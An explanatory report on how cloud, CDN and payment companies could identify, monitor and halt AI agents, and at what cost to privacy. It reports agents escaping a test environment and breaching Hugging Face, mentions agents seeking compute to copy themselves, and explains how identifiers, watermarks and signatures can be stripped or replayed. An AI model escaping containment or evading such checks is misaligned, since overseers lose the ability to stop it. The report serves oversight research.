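# Tracking AI agents through cloud, web and payment companies: ability to stop them and privacy costs

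## What is infrastructure-level visibility into AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by acting through software tools, with little human supervision. An agent can compare flights, fill in the booking form and pay, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses such agents, and where, why and how. Infrastructure-level visibility is the part of that information that companies receive because an agent's activity runs through their machines, whether or not the person running the agent cooperates.

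An AI agent involves several parties. Its user is the person or organisation whose instructions it follows. Its operator is the company or person that runs it, for itself or for users; Chan and colleagues call a company that does this a "deployer". For an agent service from OpenAI or Anthropic, the subscriber is the user and the company is the operator. If somebody instead installs agent software on their own machine or a rented one, no company operates it for them, and the agent is self-hosted. Most current agents also rely on a large language model for their reasoning, and the company that runs this model for others is the model provider. A commercial operator is often its own model provider. A self-hosted agent may query a model provider over the internet or use a model on the user's own machine.

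Intermediaries are the companies whose systems an agent must pass through to act. Compute providers, such as Amazon Web Services, rent out the processors and servers that agents or their models run on. Content delivery networks (CDNs), such as Cloudflare and Akamai, place servers in front of websites to pass on, filter and record requests. Payment rails, which move money, include card networks such as Mastercard, bank transfer systems and stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency).

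### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues assess three measures. They apply them first to operators, who can see all of an agent's inputs and outputs because they run the system.

An agent identifier is a mark that travels with an agent's actions. The weakest form shows the recipient only that some agent is involved, while stronger forms identify the particular agent, or its user or operator. The operator attaches the mark, and its form depends on the agent's output. It could be a watermark hidden in an image's data, or a header, a line of text that software sends with a request to a website or bank. The scheme's designer must also decide who can read the mark. For a payment, that might be only the bank, or also the seller or other agents. An identifier can link to an "agent card", a file that lists the agent's goal, its permissions, the tools it can use, its test results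 and the parties behind it.

Chan and colleagues describe how identifiers would help against fraud. Third parties report an agent that runs financial scams, the regulator matches the identifier in the transactions to the agent card, and the regulator asks the operator to investigate the agent or shut it down. This fails if the fraudster leaves the identifier off, which fraudsters have every reason to do, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries can easily remove watermarks. Identifiers are therefore most useful where the recipient refuses to deal with agents that lack one.

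Real-time monitoring is automated checking of activity as it happens. Software compares each action with a set of rules and lets it through, blocks it or holds it until the user confirms, much as a bank suspends an account over a suspicious payment. An operator can check everything its agents do, while a shop, bank or other service can check the requests that reach it. Neither has to store anything, because the software uses each action only while checking it. Chan and colleagues compare this to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete harmful messages instantly without anyone keeping a chat history.

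AI companies already check some customers' traffic without storing it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, while automated systems still check each interaction separately. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a page on the company's most capable systems, real-time classifiers still check all traffic from customers whose data Anthropic does not retain.

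Both companies have also found that monitoring without stored logs can catch an act that breaks a rule by itself, but misses harm that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company stores data because sophisticated misuse can run across many tasks, sessions and accounts, and a system that discards each interaction immediately can't compare them. Anthropic now keeps prompts and responses from its most capable models for at least thirty days by default. Both companies are introducing systems in which software searches stored material for patterns while the customer controls the storage or holds the encryption keys.

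An activity log is a stored record of some of an agent's inputs and actions. An operator can log the whole run, and a shop or other service can log its own dealings with the agent. The operator's log may show why the agent acted as it did, since it can include reasoning and use of memory, while the shop's log gives a better view of the effects. Chan and colleagues argue that some logs may have to be kept after the agent stops running, because damage can surface late and because a user can start a second agent with the first one's memory. A more detailed log is more useful to an investigator, but it costs more to store and analyse and reveals more about the user.

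### From operators to intermediaries

All three measures are easiest to apply at the companies that operate agents. Starting there was reasonable in 2024, because only companies offered access to the most capable models and their services were more convenient than running one's own. But Chan and colleagues also noted that users can download an agent and run it on rented or private hardware, and that malicious users may do so to avoid detection.

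OpenClaw, a free program that has since become popular, falls into that gap. It turns a language model into a personal assistant with access to the user's files, e-mail and browser. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), it collected more than 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within five months of its first code, though stars are a poor measure of use. *Governance by Design* (2026) puts the number of monthly users above two million, a rough estimate based on site traffic and downloads. OpenClaw can use a model from a large provider or one that runs locally. With a local model, there is no model provider either.

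A self-hosted agent leaves records, but the user holds them. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the records left by one such agent, OpenClaw. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk after each action and compared the copies to see which files had changed. Most of the relevant data was in one hidden folder, which held settings, passwords and keys, memory notes, scheduled tasks, and transcripts of conversations, tool use and reasoning. This record is likely to be richer than any held by an outside company, but an investigator needs the disk to read it, and whoever controls the disk can delete the folder.

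So there is no company between such a user and the agent that could label it, monitor it or switch it off. But the agent still needs a computer to run on, websites to use and, for many purposes, money. Other companies usually supply these, so attention has moved to them. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and websites could turn away agents without identifiers, and that compute providers could ask customers with very large deployments to prove they have adopted visibility measures.

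There are ways around both. An agent that clicks through a website's ordinary pages as a person would does not have to identify itself, and a user with enough hardware at home can run an agent without a compute provider. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan accepts that visibility is "much more difficult" to obtain when no operator has access to the agent's inputs and outputs.

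### An agent orders a medicine

Suppose a woman has told her AI agent to reorder her antidepressant every month, a legal and private purchase. The agent is self-hosted on a server she rents from a compute provider, and it sends prompts to a model provider. Each month it opens an online pharmacy's website, which is served through a CDN. It then logs in with her password, submits her prescription and pays with her card.

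Another user might send an agent along the same route with a forged opioid prescription and have it place the order at forty pharmacies. The companies along the route would normally learn roughly the following about any one order.

| Company | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The instructions, and any text the agent passes to the model, probably including the medicine's name | Steps the agent takes without consulting the model; anything at all, if the model is local |
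| Compute provider | Who rents the server, how heavily it runs, and which network addresses it contacts | The content of the order, unless the provider inspects the machine itself |
| CDN | The requests to the pharmacy in readable form, including the order | The user's instructions; dealings with websites outside this CDN |
| Pharmacy | The medicine, the prescription, the patient's name and address | Whether an agent placed the order, unless it carries an identifier; orders at other pharmacies |
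| Payment network | Card number, pharmacy's name and location, date, total | Usually the medicine and the cardholder's name; the user's instructions |

A CDN can read requests to a website even though web traffic is encrypted, because it answers in the website's name and needs the website's keys to do so. It decrypts each request, inspects it, and opens a second connection to the website behind it. Xin, Lin and Yang (2023), in *Quantifying User Password Exposure to Third-Party CDNs*, tested 12,451 popular websites that used a CDN and had a login form, and found that 33% of them, including health and finance sites, passed users' passwords to the CDN in readable form. However, a CDN that can read a request does not necessarily store it. According to Cloudflare's *Default HTTP Privacy*, the company's machines process requests in memory and write to disk only content meant to be cached for later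 visitors.

The model provider is more likely to have a record of what the user wanted. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to thirty days, with exceptions for customers it has approved. The payment network sees the least. Mastercard's *Global Privacy Notice* lists the card number, the merchant's name and location, the date and the total, and states that Mastercard generally does not need the cardholder's name to process a payment. Mastercard may collect the items purchased when it handles fraud or a dispute, and the bank that issued the card knows whose card it is. The table's entry for the compute provider is the least certain, because the provider physically controls the server and may be able to read far more than it does.

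Suppose a user has an AI agent send forged orders to forty pharmacies. Each pharmacy sees one order, which may look normal. If the user pays with one card, the card network sees forty pharmacy payments but not what was bought. A content delivery network (CDN) might notice the repetition among the pharmacies it serves if it compared requests across different customers' websites. The model provider, if there is one, may have received the user's plain instruction. No single company has all the evidence, and a system that combined their records would expose a legitimate order for antidepressants as thoroughly as the forged orders.

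### What it takes to stop an agent

Chan and colleagues are clear that visibility does not reduce risk by itself, since somebody has to act on it. Getting from a harmful act to a stopped agent takes five steps:

1. Notice that something harmful is happening.
2. Attribute the act to a particular agent, and to the operator or user behind it.
3. Reach a party that controls something the agent needs, such as its server, its model account or its card.
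4. Act, by having that party suspend the server, close the account or block the payment.
5. Confirm that the agent has stopped and that no copy of it carries on elsewhere.

Halting capacity is the chance that someone stops a harmful agent and all its copies, and confirms that they have stopped, within a given time. Records mainly help people notice the agent, attribute its actions and confirm the stop. Reaching the right party and getting that party to act depend more on contracts, legal powers and whether anyone is on duty.

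A victim's own defences can stop AI agents without anyone knowing where the agents came from. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026, and that 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without knowing its source. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. However, the victim cannot tell from its own defences whether the same agents are active elsewhere.

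Missing information can also lead a company to cut off far too many users. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

Perez's study of reported incidents suggests that harmful AI is rarely stopped. Two language models coded about 1,400 incidents, and the analysis found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that Perez kept. Reported incidents are a skewed sample, so that percentage is only a rough guide. Where an agent could have been stopped, the main obstacle was a lack of technical capacity, and a lack of legal authority was a lesser one. Other assessments are consistent with this. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) presents tracing an agent to its owner as a problem that nobody had formally defined before, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on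 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) rates infrastructure for agents as less mature for detecting and remedying harm. Confirming that an agent has been stopped is also difficult because agents can start other agents, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for telling when one had done so.

The records that could help stop AI agents also let companies and governments watch ordinary users, and they concentrate knowledge in a few firms. Any gain in the ability to stop agents has to be weighed against these two dangers, both of which Chan and colleagues named. They called for further study of their measures rather than immediate adoption, including study of how to limit the damage, and suggested voluntary standards as one way to experiment. Later the same year, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) went further, urging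 governments to proactively support agent identifiers and visibility standards. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that an agent can be linked to a legal identity without making that identity public. Access might be limited to authorised parties, for instance when they need it for legal action.

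## What can cloud and compute providers see and record?

When an agent is self-hosted on a rented server, the compute provider is the company closest to it, but the provider usually doesn't know what the agent is doing.

### Four layers of data

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used privacy policies and interviews with six providers to establish what these companies already collect. The data falls into four layers, which the table applies to the agent that reorders an antidepressant each month from a rented server.

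| Layer | Contents | What it would show about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity and billing | Name, billing address, card details, times and network addresses of log-ins | Who rents the server, if the details are genuine |
| Resource use | Number and type of machines, hours rented, processor load, power consumption | A small server that is idle most of the time |
| Network metadata | Amount and timing of traffic, addresses at the other end | Frequent contact with a model provider, and a monthly connection to a CDN |
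| Content of the machine | Programs, files, passwords, data in memory | The user's instructions, the medicine and the pharmacy log-in |

A cloud provider can learn only a limited amount from an agent's network traffic. Encryption hides what the agent sends, and because the pharmacy uses a CDN, the address the provider sees may serve thousands of other websites. The provider can still sometimes see the website's name when the connection opens. Steady traffic to a model provider is probably the best sign that a server hosts an agent, but a translation tool or a customer-service chatbot produces the same traffic.

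Providers don't normally look at the fourth layer. According to Heim and colleagues, they read customers' data without permission only when this is necessary to keep their systems running or required by law. A court order could therefore produce a great deal of data. For instance, OpenClaw keeps its transcripts and settings in one folder. On a rented server, that folder is stored on the provider's disk unless the user has deleted it.

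Customers can also falsify some layers more easily than others. Heim and colleagues found that customers can fake much of their identity information but can hardly alter the record of which machines they rented and for how long. This is a problem for anyone tracing agents, because the name on the account is the provider's most useful information for that purpose, and the rental record is nearly useless.

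### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues want governments to regulate the most advanced AI through compute providers, much as they use banks against money laundering, and describe four roles the providers could play.

As a securer, a provider guards its buildings, updates its machines and keeps customers' systems apart to stop people from stealing models or disrupting the services that depend on them. As a record keeper, it stores information about customers and how they use its machines, and shares some of it when a law or warrant requires. Investigators could use these records to link a system to a real person or company after an incident. As a verifier, it checks that customers are who they say they are and that their machines are doing the kind of work they declared. As an enforcer, it limits or refuses service to customers who break the rules.

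Heim and colleagues consider record keeping and closing accounts highly feasible because providers already do both. Checking the type of work is probably feasible for very large jobs. But a provider currently can't act against one particular model on a customer's machines without looking at the customer's code or data. This limit applies to one of their own examples of enforcement, disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. A provider can close the account that hosts a harmful agent once somebody identifies it, but it has no good way to find the agent on its own.

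### A customer check for large training runs

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a company to verify who its customers are before or while serving them. Banks have had to do this for decades. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar rules for compute providers, but only for customers who use enormous amounts of computing power.

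Their threshold is a total number of operations, meaning single calculations such as one multiplication. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate the total without seeing the customer's work:

operations ≈ number of chips × top speed of each chip × time rented × share of that speed actually used

Egan and Heim suggest initially setting the threshold at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and revising it regularly. A US executive order issued soon afterwards set its own reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which would take tens of thousands of Nvidia's H100 chips about three months to perform.

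The provider would keep a running total for each customer, with warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. The check might cover the company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). The provider would collect the directors' and owners' home addresses, dates of birth and government identity numbers, and compare them with official registers. It would also ask what the computing power was for, and watch for usage that didn't fit the answer.

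Most of this information would stay with the provider, which would report customers to the government only if they matched an official high-risk profile. A customer might match by being on a sanctions list, having strong links to a country of concern, having unexplained funding, or requesting far more computing power than the leading models need. The provider would also keep records of the customers it had served and refused. The government could order it to cut off a customer who broke the rules.

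### How well the proposals fit agents

Both proposals are mainly about training large models. Egan and Heim leave the running of finished models for later work. Heim and colleagues consider models that run at large scale, but their definition of a compute provider excludes companies that sell access to ready-made models, and many agents rely on models accessed this way.

A threshold suits training because training takes a huge amount of computation and is hard to split up. The chips need fast connections, so developers prefer a single large cluster. Egan and Heim expect nearly every customer to be either far below the threshold or well above it. Nearly all agents will be far below it. An agent's control program, which tracks the goal, consults the model and carries out each step, can run on one of the cheapest servers a cloud provider offers. The heavy calculation happens at the model provider,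 and the server mostly waits for replies. Even if the user rents an H100 and runs a model on it, that one chip would need thousands of years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Agents' work is also trivial to split up. Someone who wants forty agents to place forty forged orders can rent forty small servers from several providers, and the servers never need to communicate.

A provider might instead look for patterns of use that are typical of agents. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers (programs that sort cases into types) that used technical data about the machines to distinguish ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. Researchers had mostly produced the test data themselves on a few types of hardware, so results on real customers could be worse. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If a classifier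 for agents were equally accurate, it would misjudge about 50,000 of every million small servers a provider ran it on. It would also not distinguish harmful agents from harmless ones, and nearly all agents are harmless.

Resource use is more informative about very large deployments. Running more copies of a model, or running them faster, takes more computing power, so a provider could notice a customer with thousands of copies on rented chips. But from outside, those copies would look much like a popular chatbot. Heim and colleagues suggest that future rules for deployed systems could depend on other things, including how freely a system can reach the internet and how much it acts without direct supervision. These criteria fit agents much better than a count of operations. But power consumption doesn't show how independently a system acts, so a provider would have to rely on what the customer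 declares.

Of the measures proposed for compute providers, identity checks apply best to AI agents. Egan and Heim mention in a footnote that an AI agent might try to obtain computing power, for example to copy itself, and argue that providers should make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities. An agent that wanted its own server would then have to steal an identity or persuade somebody to lend it one. However, the check helps only if it covers small accounts, which the proposed threshold exempts.

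### US rules on cloud customers

The first US plan for such checks did cover small accounts, because it had no computing threshold. In 2021 President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies verify and record the identity of people applying for accounts, to combat malicious hacking. Egan and Heim proposed building on the order with a light check for all customers and a thorough one for those near the frontier of AI development.

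Commerce had not put the earlier order into effect when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI in 2023. The new order also required providers to report foreign customers who used US cloud services to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Early in 2024 the department proposed a rule to implement these requirements. As Heim and colleagues describe it, US providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of all foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. The government could also require a provider to restrict a foreign account, or a whole jurisdiction, with a record of malicious hacking through US services. The proposal did not cover American customers, so it would not have identified a domestic fraudster who ran an agent on an American server.

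The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Trump's 2021 order remained in place, so there was still a legal basis for identity checks, but the status of the 2024 proposal is unclear.

Meanwhile, lawmakers and officials had turned to a gap in US export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 Commerce Department opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

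A bill introduced in Congress in 2023 would have prohibited support for the remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, arguing that US cloud and chip companies could lose market share while China built its own capability or found access elsewhere. According to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), in June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

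The Commerce Department acted before Congress did, through a rule from its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that the supplier knows will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them indirectly. Data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

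This is a customer check with legal force, but it won't help much with agents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance" counted across linked data centres, or roughly 750 H100 chips. An agent's control program may not need any of these chips. The rule also depends mainly on where a customer's company has its headquarters, though it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

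### What encryption and ownership hide

On an ordinary server, the provider's system software manages the customer's memory and can in principle read it. Confidential computing prevents this. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts what the program keeps in memory with a key the provider can't obtain. The chip can also sign a statement of which program it has loaded, so the customer or a regulator can check remotely that nobody has replaced it. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel, and Heim and colleagues report that cloud companies increasingly offer it.

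The provider of a confidential server can still see who pays, how heavily the machine is used and where its traffic goes, and can still switch the machine off, but it cannot see the content. This changes little in day-to-day monitoring, because providers rarely look at content. After an incident, however, the provider of an ordinary server can copy the agent's files if it receives a court order, while the provider of a confidential server may have only encrypted data to hand over if the user has also encrypted the disk and kept the keys.

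The same technology could help a regulator. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use it to prove a single fact, such as that it ran a particular safety test on a model, without revealing anything else. By extension, a customer might prove that a server runs an agent program with logging switched on. That would be weaker evidence than proof of a test, because an agent's behavior also depends on the instructions and web pages it reads after the program starts. In 2024 these techniques had not yet been fully validated in commercial use.

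A user who owns the computer has no compute provider. Egan and Heim count this as a reason to prefer rules on cloud access to rules on chip sales, because a provider can end a rental at any time but a seller cannot recall a chip. Owned hardware leaves a fairly small gap in the oversight of large training runs, because few companies can afford the data centres, and Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to those companies' internal use. The gap is much bigger for agents, since an ordinary laptop can run the control program. The user's internet company still sees which addresses the laptop contacts, and any outside model provider still receives the agent's prompts.

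### Objections to customer checks

Egan and Heim acknowledge that industry would fiercely resist rules that exposed customers' data, and compare this to the 2016 dispute over the FBI's request that Apple help unlock a phone. They say their scheme needs only billing data, such as chip type and hours, and does not need access to the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues add that the customers concerned are a small number of companies, and that European data-protection law shields individuals much more strictly than firms.

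Compliance could be expensive, but Egan and Heim expect cloud companies to spend far less on it than US financial institutions, which spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, according to an estimate they cite. They reason that the threshold would cover only a handful of customers, at providers large enough to handle the work.

In 2023 the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, criticised the plan to verify every foreign cloud customer, arguing that it would be ineffective against cyber threats, harm privacy and make American cloud services less competitive. Heim and colleagues do not defend the broad plan, but reply that their own proposal avoids much of the burden because it covers only frontier AI. Both papers call for international agreement on the rules to discourage customers from moving to providers in other countries.

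Experience in banking suggests that some customers would try to evade the checks and some providers would neglect them. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, people began to split large sums into smaller ones. Many banks also failed to comply with the reporting rules for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim recommend substantial fines and rewards for whistleblowers. They also want providers to compare customer lists, so that nobody can stay below the threshold by spreading work across several providers. A cryptographic method called private set intersection would let two companies find the customers they share without revealing their other customers, though US competition law might limit such cooperation.

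Most of these replies depend on the threshold. A scheme that identified the person behind the forged prescriptions would have to cover anyone who rents a small server, including hobbyists and the woman reordering her antidepressant. It could no longer rely on customers being few or being companies, and it would be close to the broad plan that Heim and colleagues declined to defend. A light check would add little to the card details that providers already hold, and a fraudster might get past it with a stolen card. A check strict enough to stop a determined fraudster would require providers to collect identity documents from a very large number of people who have done nothing wrong.

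## How do websites and content delivery networks identify agents?

A website or CDN can use the technical details of a request to guess whether an agent sent it, or it can rely on a label from the agent's operator.

### Signals in an ordinary request

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts the available signals into three groups. A visitor's software has to send some of them, such as its network address and the details it uses to set up an encrypted connection. Others are optional, such as a password or the User-Agent header, which the software uses to identify itself. The server adds its own observations, such as the time and the location of the machine that received the request.

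All of these are weak evidence about agents. A network address identifies a connection, and the software using it can change. If an agent runs on a rented server, the address belongs to the cloud company, which may have assigned it to a different customer a week earlier. Thousands of people can share one address through a VPN. A fraudster can also use a "residential proxy" to send one agent's requests through thousands of household connections.

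The User-Agent header is free text. Meunier (2025) points out in *Web bot auth Glossary* that anyone can copy another program's header, and that even an honest agent may want to present itself as an ordinary browser so that pages display properly. Timing makes it easy to spot an agent that opens hundreds of pages a minute, but not one that reorders a prescription once a month.

CDNs also combine technical details, such as the options a program offers when it opens an encrypted connection, into a "fingerprint". Cloudflare (2026) says its analysts look for new fingerprints that suddenly appear on many websites, which can indicate a new automation tool. But a fingerprint identifies a type of software, and an agent that controls a real browser will largely have that browser's fingerprint. Fingerprinting also reduces privacy, because advertisers can use the same details to track people.

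A website's request log usually has one line per request, with the time, the network address, the page and the User-Agent header. Cloudflare can compile such logs and send them to the website's owner. If a woman's agent runs on a rented server and reorders her antidepressant, the pharmacy's log would contain a few lines a month from that server's address. An investigator could take the address to the compute provider, but the log wouldn't show whether an agent, a simple script or a person had opened the pages.

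### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, lets an operator sign its agents' requests. It relies on a pair of cryptographic keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to produce one. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, sets out the procedure:

1. The operator creates the keys and publishes the public one in a key directory, a file at a fixed location on its own web domain.
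2. When an agent makes a request, the operator's software selects the parts to sign, adds the current time and an expiry time, and computes a signature with the private key.
3. The software attaches three headers to the request: the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the key directory.
4. The website, or more often the CDN in front of it, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later requests.
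5. The website or CDN checks that the signature matches the signed parts and has not expired. It can then allow, limit, block or log the request under the operator's name.

Suppose the woman switches from her self-hosted agent to a commercial service at the invented address agents.example. A simplified version of its request to the pharmacy might look like this, with the long codes shortened:

```
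GET /prescriptions/refill HTTP/1.1
Host: pharmacy.example
User-Agent: ExampleAgent/2.0
Signature-Agent: "agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796472000; expires=1796472060;
    keyid="poqkLGiy..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOwHdyH...:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| GET and Host | The page the agent wants, and the website it is on |
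| User-Agent | The name the software gives itself, which anyone could copy |
| Signature-Agent | Where to find the operator's public key |
| "@authority" "signature-agent" | The signed parts: the pharmacy's domain and the line above |
| created and expires | Noon on 5 December 2026 and one minute later, in seconds since 1970 |
| keyid | A code computed from the public key, which shows the checker which key to use |
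| tag | A marker that this signature is for Web Bot Auth and no other purpose |
| Signature | The signature itself |

The draft specification recommends that a signature expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it doesn't check whether somebody has already used a signature. Anyone who got a copy of these headers could attach them to a different request to the same pharmacy until the signature expired.

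This is possible because the signature in the example covers little of the request. The protocol requires the operator to sign only the website's domain. Signing the page address is optional. The signature covers the request's body, where an order would normally be, only if the agent also sends and signs a short code computed from the body. Most automated requests fetch a page and have no body, so the protocol doesn't cover the body by default.

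That default is a weakness if the pharmacy later needs evidence. With a minimal signature, the pharmacy could show from its records that the service contacted it at noon, but not that the service ordered a particular drug. The pharmacy would also need to have kept the public key, since operators replace their keys from time to time.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender had access to the operator's private key and recently signed a request to this website. This is much stronger evidence of identity than a User-Agent header. If the pharmacy receives forged prescriptions in requests with a valid signature from agents.example, it knows which company to contact.

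The proof depends on the operator keeping its key safe. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can only remove the key from its directory, and each website will keep accepting the thief's signatures until it updates its stored copy of the directory.

A signature usually doesn't identify the user. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic with one key for the whole service, though Amazon plans to introduce keys for individual customers. With a shared key, a pharmacy would see the same identity for someone reordering an antidepressant and someone using a forged opioid prescription.

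A signature also doesn't necessarily show that an AI agent was involved. Cloudflare runs a remote browser called Browser Run, which customers control through software. Some use it for AI agents and others to take screenshots or create PDFs, and the same public entry in Cloudflare's directory covers both. Standards have also often failed to distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). If an agent starts a second agent to do part of a task, the website can't tell which of them it is dealing with from a signature that names the platform.

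A signature is also no evidence that an agent is harmless, which Cloudflare judges separately. According to its *Verified bots*, Cloudflare gives a bot or agent "Verified" status if it identifies itself reliably and Cloudflare has not seen it abuse websites. A bot or agent can meet the first condition with a signature or a published list of network addresses, among other ways. Cloudflare labels each verified service "direct" if only the operator can send requests through it, or "intermediary" if many users can. It warns that a website may trust an intermediary's operator without trusting every user who directs an agent through it.

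### Who signs, and the state of the standard

OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Cloudflare all sign at least some requests from their platforms. In August 2025, Lee's *The age of agents* announced the first group that Cloudflare recognised as "signed agents": OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, and the remote-browser companies Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare now classes such services as verified intermediaries. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* describes how Visa and Mastercard have built their own schemes for shopping agents on Web Bot Auth.

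Even the large companies have not fully adopted the protocol. Google calls its version experimental and signs only some of its agent's requests. It advises websites to keep checking network addresses by default and to treat signatures as a supplement.

Operators sign mainly because websites might otherwise block them. A presentation on reCAPTCHA, Google's system for telling people from bots, at a 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) described agents as "guilty by association" with abusive automation, and argued that they would need special treatment to succeed. Websites also have commercial reasons to want signatures. A website that wants to charge an AI crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, needs to know who owns it. Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme on the same day that it began testing a service for charging these crawlers.

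The IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, chartered a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. Under the IETF charter, the group was to submit its specifications for approval in April 2026 and a guide to running the system in August. It did not adopt its first draft, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), until 1 September. As of December 2026, the protocol is still a draft, although companies have used it on live traffic for more than a year.

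### Cloudflare's proposals for identifying users

In November 2026 Cloudflare shifted its attention from the platform sending a request to the user behind the request. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that an agent running on a remote platform hides its user from the website. The website sees the platform's address and browser, so it loses many of the signals it normally uses to recognise a regular customer or a known fraudster.

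*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports Cloudflare's principle that users and websites should have the same business relationship and security duties whether or not an agent comes between them. Under this principle, a website should be able to recognise the user, the agent and the agent's operator, and hold each accountable. Cloudflare sells tools for managing bots, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. It predicts that agents may soon account for more browsing than people do, but gives no figure for their current share. *The Internet has a second audience* (Cloudflare, 2026) puts automated traffic at more than half of what reaches Cloudflare's customers' sites, but that includes search engines and other bots that aren't agents.

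The November paper sets out a four-level scale of user identity. Different tasks require different amounts of information. A pharmacy needs the patient's name to fill a prescription, while a shop selling socks needs only payment. Meunier's glossary distinguishes between an agent that proves which company runs it, one that proves it is acting for a particular account holder, and one that proves only a single fact, such as the user's age. Flanagan adds that a website can often check that an agent has permission to do something without learning who gave it.

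Cloudflare also announced a coalition called Trusted Agent Delegation, which is meant to propose open standards to the IETF so that agents can prove what they are and whom they work for. Cloudflare did not name the coalition's members in its announcement, so it is hard to judge how much support the plan has among the companies that operate agents. Their support is essential because, when an agent runs on a remote platform, the operator is the party that knows which user is behind a request. Cloudflare is already experimenting with a standard header that operators could use to send information about the user to the website.

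Some tools were available to Cloudflare's customers immediately. Website owners could see which agents visited, block some agents only on pages with advertisements, and use a "Hashed User ID" to act against a single abusive user of a shared agent.

### How a Hashed User ID works

A hash function turns text into a short string that looks random. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody has a practical way to recover the text from the string alone. This lets a company recognise a returning username without storing the username.

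Cloudflare introduced an identifier for website accounts in March 2026. When somebody logs in to a participating website, Cloudflare reads the username as the request passes through and converts it into an identifier. This service does not store the username. The website's owner can then see the account's activity, including the network addresses, locations and browsers it has used, and can add the identifier to the request logs that Cloudflare sends.

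Suppose a pharmacy discovers that one customer of agents.example has sent it forged prescriptions. Blocking the whole service would also block the woman with the antidepressant. With Hashed User IDs, the pharmacy can block only the forger's account, without asking the agent service to identify either user. The method works only after a login, so it can't distinguish between users who order as guests. The forger can also open another account under a new email address, which produces a new identifier. Cloudflare argues that creating convincing accounts takes more effort than switching network addresses.

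Two websites can't tell whether they share a user by comparing Hashed User IDs. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection (Early Access)*, each identifier is unique to one "zone", which is roughly one website's domain. The same email address might produce "7f3a" at one pharmacy and "c91e" at another. This protects the woman, but it also helps the forger, because if he sends orders to forty pharmacies, they will have forty unrelated identifiers.

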